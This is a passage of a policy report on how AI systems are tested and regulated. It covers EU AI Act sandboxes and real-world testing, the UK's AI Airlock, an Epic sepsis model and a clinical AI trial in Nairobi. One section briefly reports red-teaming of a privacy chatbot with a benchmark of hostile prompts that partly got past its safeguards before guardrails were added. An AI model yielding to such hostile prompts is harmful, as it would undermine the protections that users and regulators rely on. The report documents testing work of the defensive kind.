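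IMDA developed the kit with Singapore AISI and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Singtel, and drew on work in the sandbox. The kit offers guidance on testing. Who is liable when an agent harms a stranger is a separate legal question. In May the foundation listed a discussion paper by a legal working group on how existing law would assign liability for agents. The government told Parliament on 7 October that it was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). On 4 November it was still working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

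## Regulatory sandboxes: the EU's exit report and the UK's AI Airlock

In the sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires, a regulator agrees a plan with the company, supervises the work and writes a report at the end, whereas no authority supervises the tests in Singapore's assurance sandbox. The UK's medical device regulator has run its own sandbox, the AI Airlock, since 2024, largely to find out where its rules need to change.

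### From application to exit report

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either alone or jointly with other countries. The EU postponed the deadline by a year in July 2026, when it amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) summarises in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

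The Commission must also adopt an implementing regulation with detailed rules for sandboxes. This still appears to be a draft, so its details may change. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) gives the old deadline. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), commented on the draft in March, and *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) still cited it as a draft in October.

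A company applies to a sandbox with a system that is not yet on the market, or one that it will substantially modify. The EU AI Act's *Article 58* gives the authority three months to decide and makes access free for small and medium-sized companies, apart from exceptional costs. Under the draft, the authority considers whether the project raises a regulatory difficulty, how much regulators could learn from it, and how mature and innovative the system is. It could therefore reject an ordinary product that raises no such difficulty, even if the product badly needs testing.

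The company and the authority then agree a sandbox plan. Under the draft, the plan must include objectives, an end date, the legal requirements that the project covers and, where the risks warrant them, safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents, but it need not set a pass mark.

During the project, the authority explains what the law requires and helps the company identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The project may include testing in real-world conditions. If the authority finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, it can suspend the testing or end the company's participation, and it must inform the Commission's AI Office.

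Afterwards the authority has two months, under the draft, to write an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. If the company asks, the authority must also supply "written proof" of the activities the company carried out successfully.

### What the report is worth

A company can use both documents as evidence in a later conformity assessment. Market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products, must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. Under the European Commission draft, neither document has the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that its system meets the requirements. Leaving the sandbox is not approval, and it creates no presumption that the system complies.

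Article 57 does not explain how an assessor should treat an exit report that lists many unsolved problems. The sensible reading is that "positively" means giving credit for what the evidence supports, since otherwise a company would benefit from a bad result.

Few outsiders have a right to read the exit report. The Commission and the European AI Board, which coordinates national authorities, need the provider's agreement to see it. Publishing it requires the explicit agreement of both the provider and the authority. Under the draft, the authority could publish key findings that are not confidential, and it would have to answer further questions from market surveillance authorities. National authorities must publish annual reports, or abstracts of those reports, covering incidents and lessons from their sandboxes. The family of a patient harmed during a trial of the triage tool could read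 the annual report, but Article 57 gives them no right to the exit report on that tool.

The family could still sue, because under the EU AI Act participants remain liable for damage that their experiments cause to third parties. Participants avoid administrative fines under the Act if they keep to the plan and terms and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection covers fines under another law only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance. If the medical-device regulator took no part, for example, the triage company could still face a fine under medical-device law.

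### A pilot with a privacy assistant

EUSAIR, an EU-funded project, coordinates pilots to prepare for the national sandboxes. Buscemi and colleagues describe a pilot that tested a chatbot from an Italian start-up. The chatbot questions a user in English, French or Italian and drafts a data protection impact assessment, the analysis that EU privacy law requires before some risky uses of personal data. EUSAIR played the part of the national authority. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, where several of the paper's authors work, supplied the outside tester and the reporting software, so the paper partly evaluates its authors' own tool.

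The testers ran StrongReject, a public benchmark of hostile prompts, to check the chatbot's safeguards. They also wrote a test of how well the chatbot completed impact assessments with different underlying models and in different languages.

In the first StrongReject run, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded. The start-up added guardrails, and a second run showed "an observable improvement". Buscemi and colleagues give no figures, so the improvement could be small or large. Because the second run used the same benchmark, it also doesn't show whether the new guardrails stop hostile prompts in general or mainly the ones in that benchmark. Buscemi and colleagues report no result for the other test, which was much closer to the chatbot's actual job.

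EUSAIR's official exit report included the testers' report as an appendix, which recorded the test runs and the legal experts' view of the remaining risk. Technical, legal and domain experts had interpreted the same results differently, which is a good reason to give later readers the results as well as a conclusion.

The choice of tests is a weak point in such a project. Buscemi and colleagues envisage the tester selecting tests in consultation with the provider, while the authority can require a minimum set. They acknowledge that a provider who influences the selection can make its system look better by leaving tests out. Their software lists the selected tests in the report, which helps an authority that knows which ones are missing. It can also keep a log that makes later tampering with the results detectable, but the pilot did not produce one.

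### Four products in the AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) ran the AI Airlock pilot with the National Health Service and the health department from May 2024 to March 2025. About 40 developers applied, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The agency chose five, of which one became insolvent and the other four finished.

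The agency used three settings: workshops where experts discussed a problem, a "virtual" setting where developers ran their models on real or synthetic data, and hospitals, which tried products alongside their usual work. Hospital staff were not to base decisions about patients on a product's output. This arrangement resembles the shadowing study that Jabbour and colleagues recommend.

| Product | Regulatory question | Method | Published finding |
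|---|---|---|---|
| AutoImpression (Philips), which drafts the summary of a radiology report | Can one language model create test data and another judge it? | 4,000 synthetic reports, with checks by software, a language model and radiologists | The checks show promise, but a model may repeat another model's errors when judging it |
| SmartGuideline (AutoMedica), which answers questions from clinical guidelines | How can a developer reduce invented and inconsistent answers? | 436 medical questions, put to the product and to a baseline model | No invented answers from the product, 23 from the baseline |
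| OncoFlow, a language-model product for cancer care | How should a model explain its output, and does this reduce clinical performance? | Several kinds of explanation, and a workshop with experts | The methods show promise, but developers need clearer direction from regulators |
| FAMOS (Newton's Tree), which monitors other companies' medical AI | Can live monitoring improve safety, and who must report a worrying trend? | Monitoring and a review of 180 reports at two hospitals | Clinicians at one hospital relied too heavily on the AI |

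SmartGuideline searches the guidelines of NICE, England's national body for clinical guidance, and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which bases its answer on them. All 23 invented answers came from the baseline, which is good evidence that this design helps. If each had been equally likely to come from either system, the chance of this result would be about one in eight million.

The result is less informative about how often SmartGuideline invents an answer. With no failures in 436 questions, the rule of three puts the rate below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. The MHRA noted that such errors may be rare in tests before release, and recommended that guidance emphasise monitoring after release.

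The Philips project shows how hard it can be, even for experts, to judge medical text. Philips wanted more varied reports than its source data contained, so it had a language model rewrite de-identified American hospital reports with different findings. Two radiologists then compared 20 synthetic reports with the originals. Their scores showed no significant agreement on any question, and their scores for the professionalism of the language in the original reports were negatively correlated (−0.52). The MHRA suggests that the sample may have been too small, or that the radiologists may have had too little practice with the scale.

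Philips also compared the radiologists' average scores with an automated measure of clinical similarity. The correlation was 0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.71), so the measure might follow expert opinion closely or not at all. Before accepting an automated measure because it agrees with experts, a regulator needs to know how well the experts agree with one another.

FAMOS detected that clinicians were relying too heavily on a model's outputs, a problem that tests of the model alone would miss because no clinicians see the outputs in those tests. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and level of experience all contributed. The MHRA concluded that developers and hospitals need guidance on when a trend should trigger a warning and how they should share responsibility for monitoring. Without it, a hospital and its supplier could both see the warning and each wait for the other to act.

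None of these findings determined whether a product could go on sale. The terms participants signed were not legally binding, and the Philips case study carries a disclaimer that the results imply neither a defect in the product nor new requirements for the company. The pilot mainly tested the regulations, and its recommendations are addressed largely to the MHRA. But the agency named the products and published some of the figures, which neither NIST's pilot nor Singapore's sandbox did in full. Outsiders can use the report to question the companies and to check whether the agency follows its own recommendations.

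A second phase with seven more products ran from April 2025 to March 2026, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). These products included software that takes clinical notes. The second phase brought the total to 11 developers and seven regulatory problems, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page.

### Too few staff, and a choice of regulators

Supervision of this kind takes a lot of staff time. Each Airlock product had a case manager, and the project teams met at least weekly. Three of the four companies wanted to examine whether products like theirs legally counted as medical devices, but the MHRA set that question aside, partly for lack of time and resources. If each of the 27 EU countries supervised four products a year this closely, their sandboxes would cover only 108 products a year.

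The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warned in April that some national authorities may receive far more resources than others. It added that countries had to design sandboxes and recruit and train staff before the Commission had adopted its rules. The later deadline gives them another year. Countries can also share a sandbox, and the draft regulation directs authorities to use existing European testing facilities.

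The best reply to the objection about numbers is that a few projects can settle questions for many companies, as the Airlock tried to do. This depends on authorities publishing what they learn. In the EU, a company can block publication of the full exit report, but the authority may still release general findings.

The European Parliamentary Research Service also fears that providers will deliberately choose less stringent sandboxes. Article 58 gives them a reason to, because participation in any country's sandbox is meant to have the same legal effects across the EU. A company might then benefit as much from an easy project in one country as from a demanding one elsewhere. Common templates would narrow the differences, but Article 58 also provides for as much flexibility as possible for national authorities. Notified bodies may be the better safeguard, because they can read what a project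 tested and give little credit to an exit report that shows little testing, whichever country it comes from.

On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU announced a recommendation setting out common principles for regulatory sandboxes in all fields. According to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026), the Council wants countries to set clear conditions for entry, liability and exit, and procedures for stopping harmful experiments. It also encourages cross-border sandboxes and joint guidance on evaluating them. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The recommendation is not binding, so it cannot make a lenient authority stricter.

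### One authority as adviser and judge

Under Article 57, the same authority advises the company, supervises the project, decides whether to suspend it and writes the exit report. If the authority advised the triage company badly, it would have to criticise its own advice to write an honest report. The Act also requires authorities to use their discretion with the aim of supporting innovation, which could make them reluctant to stop a project they have spent months helping.

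There is a case for having the same regulator advise companies and enforce the rules. A company that can ask the regulator early may correct a fault before anyone is harmed, while a regulator that only punishes will hear about the fault late, if at all. Companies would also ask fewer honest questions if each answer could lead to a fine. Under the EU AI Act, the authority keeps its corrective powers and must report suspensions to the AI Office, so another body learns of the most serious cases.

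The Airlock had a supervisory committee and a governance board above its project teams, and their members signed declarations of interest. EU authorities could go further by having officials who did not advise the company write the exit report, but the draft regulation does not require this.

### Entry as a seal of approval

As in Singapore, customers may read participation as an endorsement. When the MHRA announced its first participants, it stated that selection "does not constitute a regulatory approval". *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) identifies the typical failure of regulatory sandboxes as people mistaking participation for technical validation or certification. It also notes that an exit report can mislead through omission, even if every result in it is genuine.

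The EU's written proof lists the activities that the company carried out successfully, while the exit report also covers results and, under the draft, serious incidents. A company could show customers the proof and refuse to publish the report, so a hospital considering the triage tool should ask for both.

Singh and colleagues propose a rule for deciding how much a test can support. First, a reviewer states the exact claim about use, D, and lists every kind of evidence whose failure would defeat it, Rel(D). The reviewer then grades the strength of each kind, e(d), as absent, weak, moderate or strong. Unclear evidence counts as absent. The claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade on the list:

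L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D).

One example is an AI agent that completes most of its tasks on simulated websites. The test has complete records that others can reproduce, so two of the grades are strong. Suppose the developer claims that the agent is also safe with people's real accounts. The evidence about hostile instructions is weak if the developer tried only a few, and the evidence about permission limits is absent if nobody checked whether they hold on real accounts. The whole claim is then graded absent. The narrower claim that the agent can complete such tasks with the simulated tools may still be graded strong.

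The same reasoning applies to SmartGuideline. There is fairly good evidence that it seldom invents answers to questions like the 436 in the test. Showing that it is safe on a hospital ward also requires evidence about how clinicians act on its answers, which another 10,000 test questions would not provide. Averaging the grades for these two claims would hide the missing evidence. NIST's index takes the worst of its three scores for a similar reason.

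The rule sets only an upper limit. It does not estimate the probability of harm, and strong grades throughout would not prove a system safe, because faults can arise from untested combinations. It also treats a claim with one weak support the same as a claim with five. An independent safeguard, such as a mechanical stop on a robot, can remove the need for some evidence about the model, but the developer must then show that the safeguard works.

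Deciding which evidence is necessary takes the most judgement. A company could raise its grade by dropping a low-graded item from the list. Singh and colleagues require reviewers to justify the selection by the hazards and any applicable standards, and do not allow them to remove an item because of its low grade. In an EU sandbox, the authority and the company could write the list into the sandbox plan, which they agree on before either knows the results.

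## Testing on the public by permission: Article 60 of the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets a company run its own test of a high-risk AI system on real people, outside a sandbox, under a plan approved by a national authority. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*, the EU created this route to speed up the development of high-risk systems, and attached conditions because a test can affect the people who take part. Article 60 does not require anyone to test a system on the public before selling it.

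The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing and border control. The second is AI in products, such as medical devices and vehicles, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, a real-world test does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service, provided that the company meets all the conditions. Otherwise, an authority could treat the test as an ordinary release, even if the company calls the product a "beta". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the Act's definitions of supply can also cover free products and a company's own use.

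### From plan to approval

The provider first writes a real-world testing plan. It must describe the test's objectives and method, the places, people and period it will cover, and how the provider will organise and monitor it. The provider then submits the plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place.

If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test is treated as approved, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Where national law does not allow this, the provider must wait for a decision. The same plan could therefore be approved automatically in one country and delayed in another. The rule protects companies from slow officials, but it also lets a test on the public begin without any official having read the plan.

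Next, the provider registers the test in an EU database and receives a unique identification number. Only the market surveillance authorities and the Commission can read the entry, unless the provider agrees to make it public. The people in the test must also receive the number, but they cannot use it to look up the entry without that agreement.

A test may last only as long as its objectives require, and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six months without new approval, but must notify the authority and explain why. The authority may relax the time limit for tests inside a sandbox.

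The provider must be established in the EU or have a legal representative there, so that the authority has someone in the EU to deal with. If an employer or hospital takes part, the provider must give it the instructions for use and everything relevant to its decision to join. The two must also sign an agreement setting out their roles and responsibilities. A good agreement could have settled part of the dispute between the triage company and the hospital in advance.

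### Duties during the test

Participants must give informed consent before the test begins. The provider must explain the test's purpose, conditions, expected duration and possible inconvenience, and how to ask for an output to be reversed or disregarded. It must also date and document the consent and give each participant a copy. This consent is separate from any consent that data protection law requires for using personal data.

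A participant can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can ask the provider to delete their personal data immediately and permanently. Withdrawal does not affect what the provider has already done. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection, though Article 60 does not specify what that involves.

The provider and any participating deployer must oversee the test through people with suitable qualifications, training and authority. It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Any ethical review that other laws require must still take place.

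If a serious incident occurs, the provider must reduce the danger at once, suspend the test or end it. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

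The authority can demand information and make unannounced inspections, remotely or on site, without waiting for a report. If it finds a breach of the conditions, it can order changes, suspend the test or end it. It must give its reasons and explain how the provider can challenge the decision.

The provider is liable for any damage caused during the test, under the liability law that applies in the country. Article 60 does not make compensation automatic, so a job applicant who lost an interview because of a faulty ranking might still have to prove what the interview was worth. Unlike a sandbox, Article 60 offers no protection from fines under the Act.

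### Police and border authorities

The Act waives the consent requirement for law enforcement when asking for consent would make the test impossible. For example, a system for picking out a wanted person in a crowd could not be tested only on people who had signed a consent form. In such cases, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people tested, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards.

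Read literally, the ban on negative effects would let police check whether a system's matches are correct but not act on them, since an arrest would surely have a negative effect on the person arrested. This would rule out trials like those in London, outside the EU, where police have acted on live facial recognition matches.

Deleting the data protects privacy but can also remove evidence. Someone who later suspected that a police test had harmed them might find no record that they were in it. The tester could keep anonymous totals of the system's failures, but these would not identify the people affected.

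Tests for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure, non-public section of the EU database. The public usually cannot see entries for other tests either, but the providers of those tests can choose to publish them.

For these systems, the supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body appointed under the same conditions. The police are therefore less likely to approve their own test, although a test may still count as approved if the supervisor doesn't respond.

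### What the 2026 amendment changed

Article 60 originally covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Other laws on testing those products still apply, so a company with a new diagnostic device cannot use Article 60 to avoid the rules on clinical studies.

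The amendment also added Article 60a for products under Section B, which includes vehicles and aircraft. The European Commission had argued in its proposal that wider real-world testing would benefit the car industry. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B at the same time, so factory robots now come under Article 60a as well.

Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow companies to run such tests. A state that allows them must adopt a framework of detailed rules and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must include "effective governance and accountability arrangements", but the amendment does not define them.

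Most of Article 60's conditions also apply to vehicles, including consent, the time limit, incident reports and liability. The rules for vehicles are stricter about approval. The provider and the authority must agree on the plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval.

Two other conditions are missing: registration in the EU database and the requirement that outputs can be reversed and disregarded. The second omission makes sense for a car, since a decision to brake can't be reversed once it has caused a collision, but it leaves people near the vehicle more dependent on the framework's other safeguards. The Act defines a test subject as a person who "participates" in the test, and it is unclear whether that includes a pedestrian who crosses the road in front of a test car. If it doesn't, only people such as passengers would have to consent.

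### Testing rules that arrived first

The rules on testing apply before the rules that the tests are meant to check.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 60, 60a and 61, on real-world testing and consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms the first date for Article 60, and its *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* confirms the same date for the provisions the amendment added. The EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

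The gap gives a company that cares only about the AI Act a reason to skip testing under Article 60. Until December 2027, it can sell a hiring tool without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, but to test the tool on applicants first, it needs a plan, approval and consent. A tool already on the market by the deadline can also stay outside most of the high-risk rules if its design does not change significantly, although tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Anti-discrimination and data protection laws apply throughout.

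Article 60 also requires the Commission to adopt an implementing act (a more detailed regulation) on what testing plans must contain. None appears to have been published by early December 2026. CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a draft Commission regulation, but that draft concerns sandboxes. A company writing an Article 60 plan therefore works from the Act's general definition, and authorities in different countries may expect different levels of detail.

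No test approved under Article 60 appears to be public yet. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, took part in a simulated sandbox with two medical uses, but that project finished in March 2026, before Article 60 applied. Tests may still have taken place, because the law keeps registrations confidential unless the provider chooses to make them public.

### Trying out a hiring tool

Suppose an employer agrees to try a company's new tool for ranking job applicants. Recruiters normally interview about 30% of applicants. The company wants to know whether the tool would lower that rate to 24% for one group, such as women or older people. The ratio of the two rates would then be 0.8, the threshold in the US rule of thumb for hiring.

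The number of applicants needed in each group depends on the size of the gap and on how much risk of error the company accepts. A common choice is 80% power at the 5% level. The test then has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists. The usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855.

A slightly more exact version gives about 860, so the company needs about 1,720 applicants in all.

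Applicants must also consent. If the employer receives 250 applications a month, split equally between the groups, and 60% of applicants agree, 150 people join each month. The test would then take about eleven and a half months, just under the twelve-month maximum. If only half agreed, it would take nearly fourteen months and could not legally finish at that employer. If the test stopped after the first six months, with 900 people, it would have only about a 53% chance of detecting the gap.

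The company can avoid this problem by working with several employers, which Article 60 allows. It would then have to check whether the tool behaves differently from one employer to another.

### Who agrees to take part

Consent can also change the answer. Applicants with gaps in their careers may guess that a machine will rank them badly and refuse to take part. Suppose that in the second group, 75% of the people the tool would select give consent, but only 55% of those it would reject do so. The selection rate among those who take part is

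(0.24 × 0.75) / (0.24 × 0.75 + 0.76 × 0.55) ≈ 30%.

If consent in the first group is unrelated to the tool's ranking, that group's rate stays at 30% and the gap disappears from the results. Overall consent would be about 60% in both groups, so comparing consent rates would not reveal the problem. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a test can be large enough and still miss the discrimination it was designed to find.

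Withdrawals can cause the same problem later. An applicant who leaves the test after a bad ranking may have her data deleted, and the company could lose a record of a failure. The company should at least count how many people refuse or withdraw at each stage and compare the applicants who took part with the employer's ordinary totals.

Consent must also be free, which is difficult to ensure when job applicants may fear that refusing will look uncooperative. The company could collect the answers itself and hide them from the recruiters, while the employer handled all other applications as usual. But people who refused would still compete with participants for the same interviews, and could lose the last place to someone the tool had wrongly promoted. Setting aside interview places for people outside the test would reduce this effect.

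### What a reversible decision tests

The employer cannot easily reverse a rejection after it has filled the job. The simplest way to keep the tool's output reversible is to run a shadowing study, in which recruiters don't see the rankings. As in the triage example, such a study would not test how people respond to the rankings.

Alternatively, recruiters could use the rankings while a second recruiter reviews every rejected application before the employer sends a refusal. This would test how people work with the tool, but with a safeguard that later customers may not have. Suppose the tool ranks 40 good candidates near the bottom, and the second recruiter reinstates 30 of them. A report on the final decisions would show ten mistakes, while an employer without the second review might make all 40. The company should therefore record the decisions before and after the review.

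Neither Article 60 nor the definition of a testing plan requires a comparison with the old routine. Without one, a gap between selection rates of 30% and 24% might come from the applicants' experience or the employer's requirements, and the tool might only reproduce it. To measure the tool's effect, the company could randomly assign applicants to recruiters with or without it. If recruiters alone would select 30% of both groups, the company would need about 1,770 people in each of the four groups to detect the same six-point change with the same power. The total of about 7,100 people is nearly four years of consenting applicants at this employer. Shadowing would probably need fewer, because it gives two decisions on each applicant.

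### Strong duties, private results

Article 60 meets most of Bovens's requirements for accountability. It names the provider as the actor and gives a public authority the power to ask questions, inspect the test and stop it. NIST's pilot and Singapore's assurance sandbox had none of these features. The provider runs the test and normally pays for it, but the authority can check the provider's account through inspections.

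The authority has no agreed basis for judging the results. Article 60 sets no pass mark and does not require the plan to include one. The company in the example could find a gap of six percentage points in selection rates, report it and still argue that the tool was ready for sale. It is also unclear whether such a gap would count as a serious incident. It may be evidence of unlawful discrimination, but an employer might be able to justify it by the demands of the job.

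An authority could close this gap by asking for a pass mark before approving a plan. The company might agree, for example, to withhold the tool if the second group's selection rate fell below 80% of the first group's. The company would also have to say how it would treat uncertainty, since a small test could produce a lower ratio by chance. The missing implementing act would be a good place to require such a commitment across the EU.

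Article 60 requires the provider to report the test's "final outcomes" to the authority, but not to publish them or send them to participants. Participants receive a copy of their consent form and the provider's contact details, but Articles 60 and 61 give them no right to learn what the test found.

Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that enforce laws protecting fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request information from the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone has broken those laws, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. An equality body could therefore act on the results of the hiring trial even though the applicants never saw them. It would first have to know about the trial, and would have to keep confidential information private.

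### The public as test subjects

A broader criticism is that the Act turns the public into test subjects for companies and regulators. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog argues that the Act builds an "experimental infrastructure" that helps determine who bears the uncertainty of new technology and whose knowledge counts. It also acknowledges that much of this infrastructure is not yet operating, which limits what anyone can say about its effects.

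The hiring example partly supports the criticism. The company gets the evidence and any later profit, while applicants who need work bear the risk of a bad ranking. Consent makes this fairer, but an applicant cannot negotiate the testing plan or decide what happens to the results.

Defenders of testing can reply that an untested release exposes many more people than a test does. If the gap is real and recruiters follow the rankings, about 52 of the 860 people in the second group would miss an interview they would otherwise have had. If employers then used the same tool on 100,000 applicants from that group each year, about 6,000 a year would miss one. Article 61 also lets people refuse to take part in the test, but that right ends when the test does.

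This is a good argument for testing, provided a bad result can delay or change the release, but Article 60 doesn't guarantee that. If the company found the gap and sold the tool unchanged, the 52 people in the trial would have missed their interviews without sparing the 6,000 who came later.

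## Field trials in clinics and in software work

A field trial compares the use of an AI system with ordinary practice, which Article 60 does not require. In 2025, researchers ran such trials of generative AI in Kenyan clinics and among experienced programmers. An older case shows why buyers need this kind of evidence. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a sepsis alert before outsiders properly checked its accuracy.

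### A sepsis alert on local patients

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

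The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

An AUC does not tell a doctor how far to trust an alert, which also depends on the score that triggers it. With the trigger set at 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, which means it caught 843. Two further measures follow:

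sensitivity (the share of cases caught) = 843 / 2,552 ≈ 33%

positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are right) = 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%

Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and they had often already noticed that patient. The model flagged only 183 patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's definition was imprecise and of little clinical use, though its analysis was not wrong. A model that uses antibiotic orders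 as input will predict sepsis quite well, but too late to help. When researchers at the University of Michigan (2024) later counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model gave higher risk scores to just 53% of the patients who developed sepsis.

### What Epic changed

Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers had left out the checking and tuning that a customer must do before using the model. On this view, each hospital has to find out whether the product works on its own patients. Local checks are necessary. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of the first version, so no single figure would have held everywhere. But a small hospital may have nobody who can do this work, and Epic knew its model better than any customer did.

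In 2022 Epic released a second version that uses an international consensus definition of sepsis and is trained on each hospital's own records. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began this work in February 2021. The Michigan paper appeared that June, so it cannot have prompted the work, though it may have influenced it later.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the new and old versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version was better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital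 that copied another's threshold could receive far too many alerts or far too few.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only about one in 69 scores above the alert threshold came within four hours of the onset of sepsis.

An alert in live use may help make its own prediction come true. The researchers counted a patient as having suspected infection only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to do both. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. They did not examine whether the alerts saved lives, which would have required a comparison with similar patients whose doctors received no alerts.

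### An AI assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, made such a comparison for AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for advice, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician still makes every decision. Penda's clinicians used the advice on real patients, whereas staff in the hospital projects of Britain's AI Airlock were not to base decisions on a product's output.

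*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, so that 57 had it and 49 did not. If Penda had asked for volunteers, the keenest or most careful clinicians might have come forward, and their patients might have done better even without the tool. Splitting the staff within each clinic also reduced the effect of differences between neighbourhoods. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

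To count errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI. In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

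The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Pairs of raters scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random mistakes by raters would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so they are unlikely to explain this one. A more serious concern is that raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end the notes in its group averaged about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked about a fever but did not write down the answer would look careless, so some of the improvement may come from fuller notes rather than better care.

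Patients reported little difference. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they did not feel better, against 4.3% in the other group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere.

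OpenAI funded the study, employed seven of its 18 authors, took part in the analysis and chose the raters. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much a funder can bias a result, but OpenAI still helped choose what to measure and how to present the findings.

### A tool that changed during the study

Penda changed AI Consult in the first month. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its responses slowed so much that some advice came too late to use, a fault that had not appeared in earlier testing. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds and adjusted the model's instructions to reduce needless alerts.

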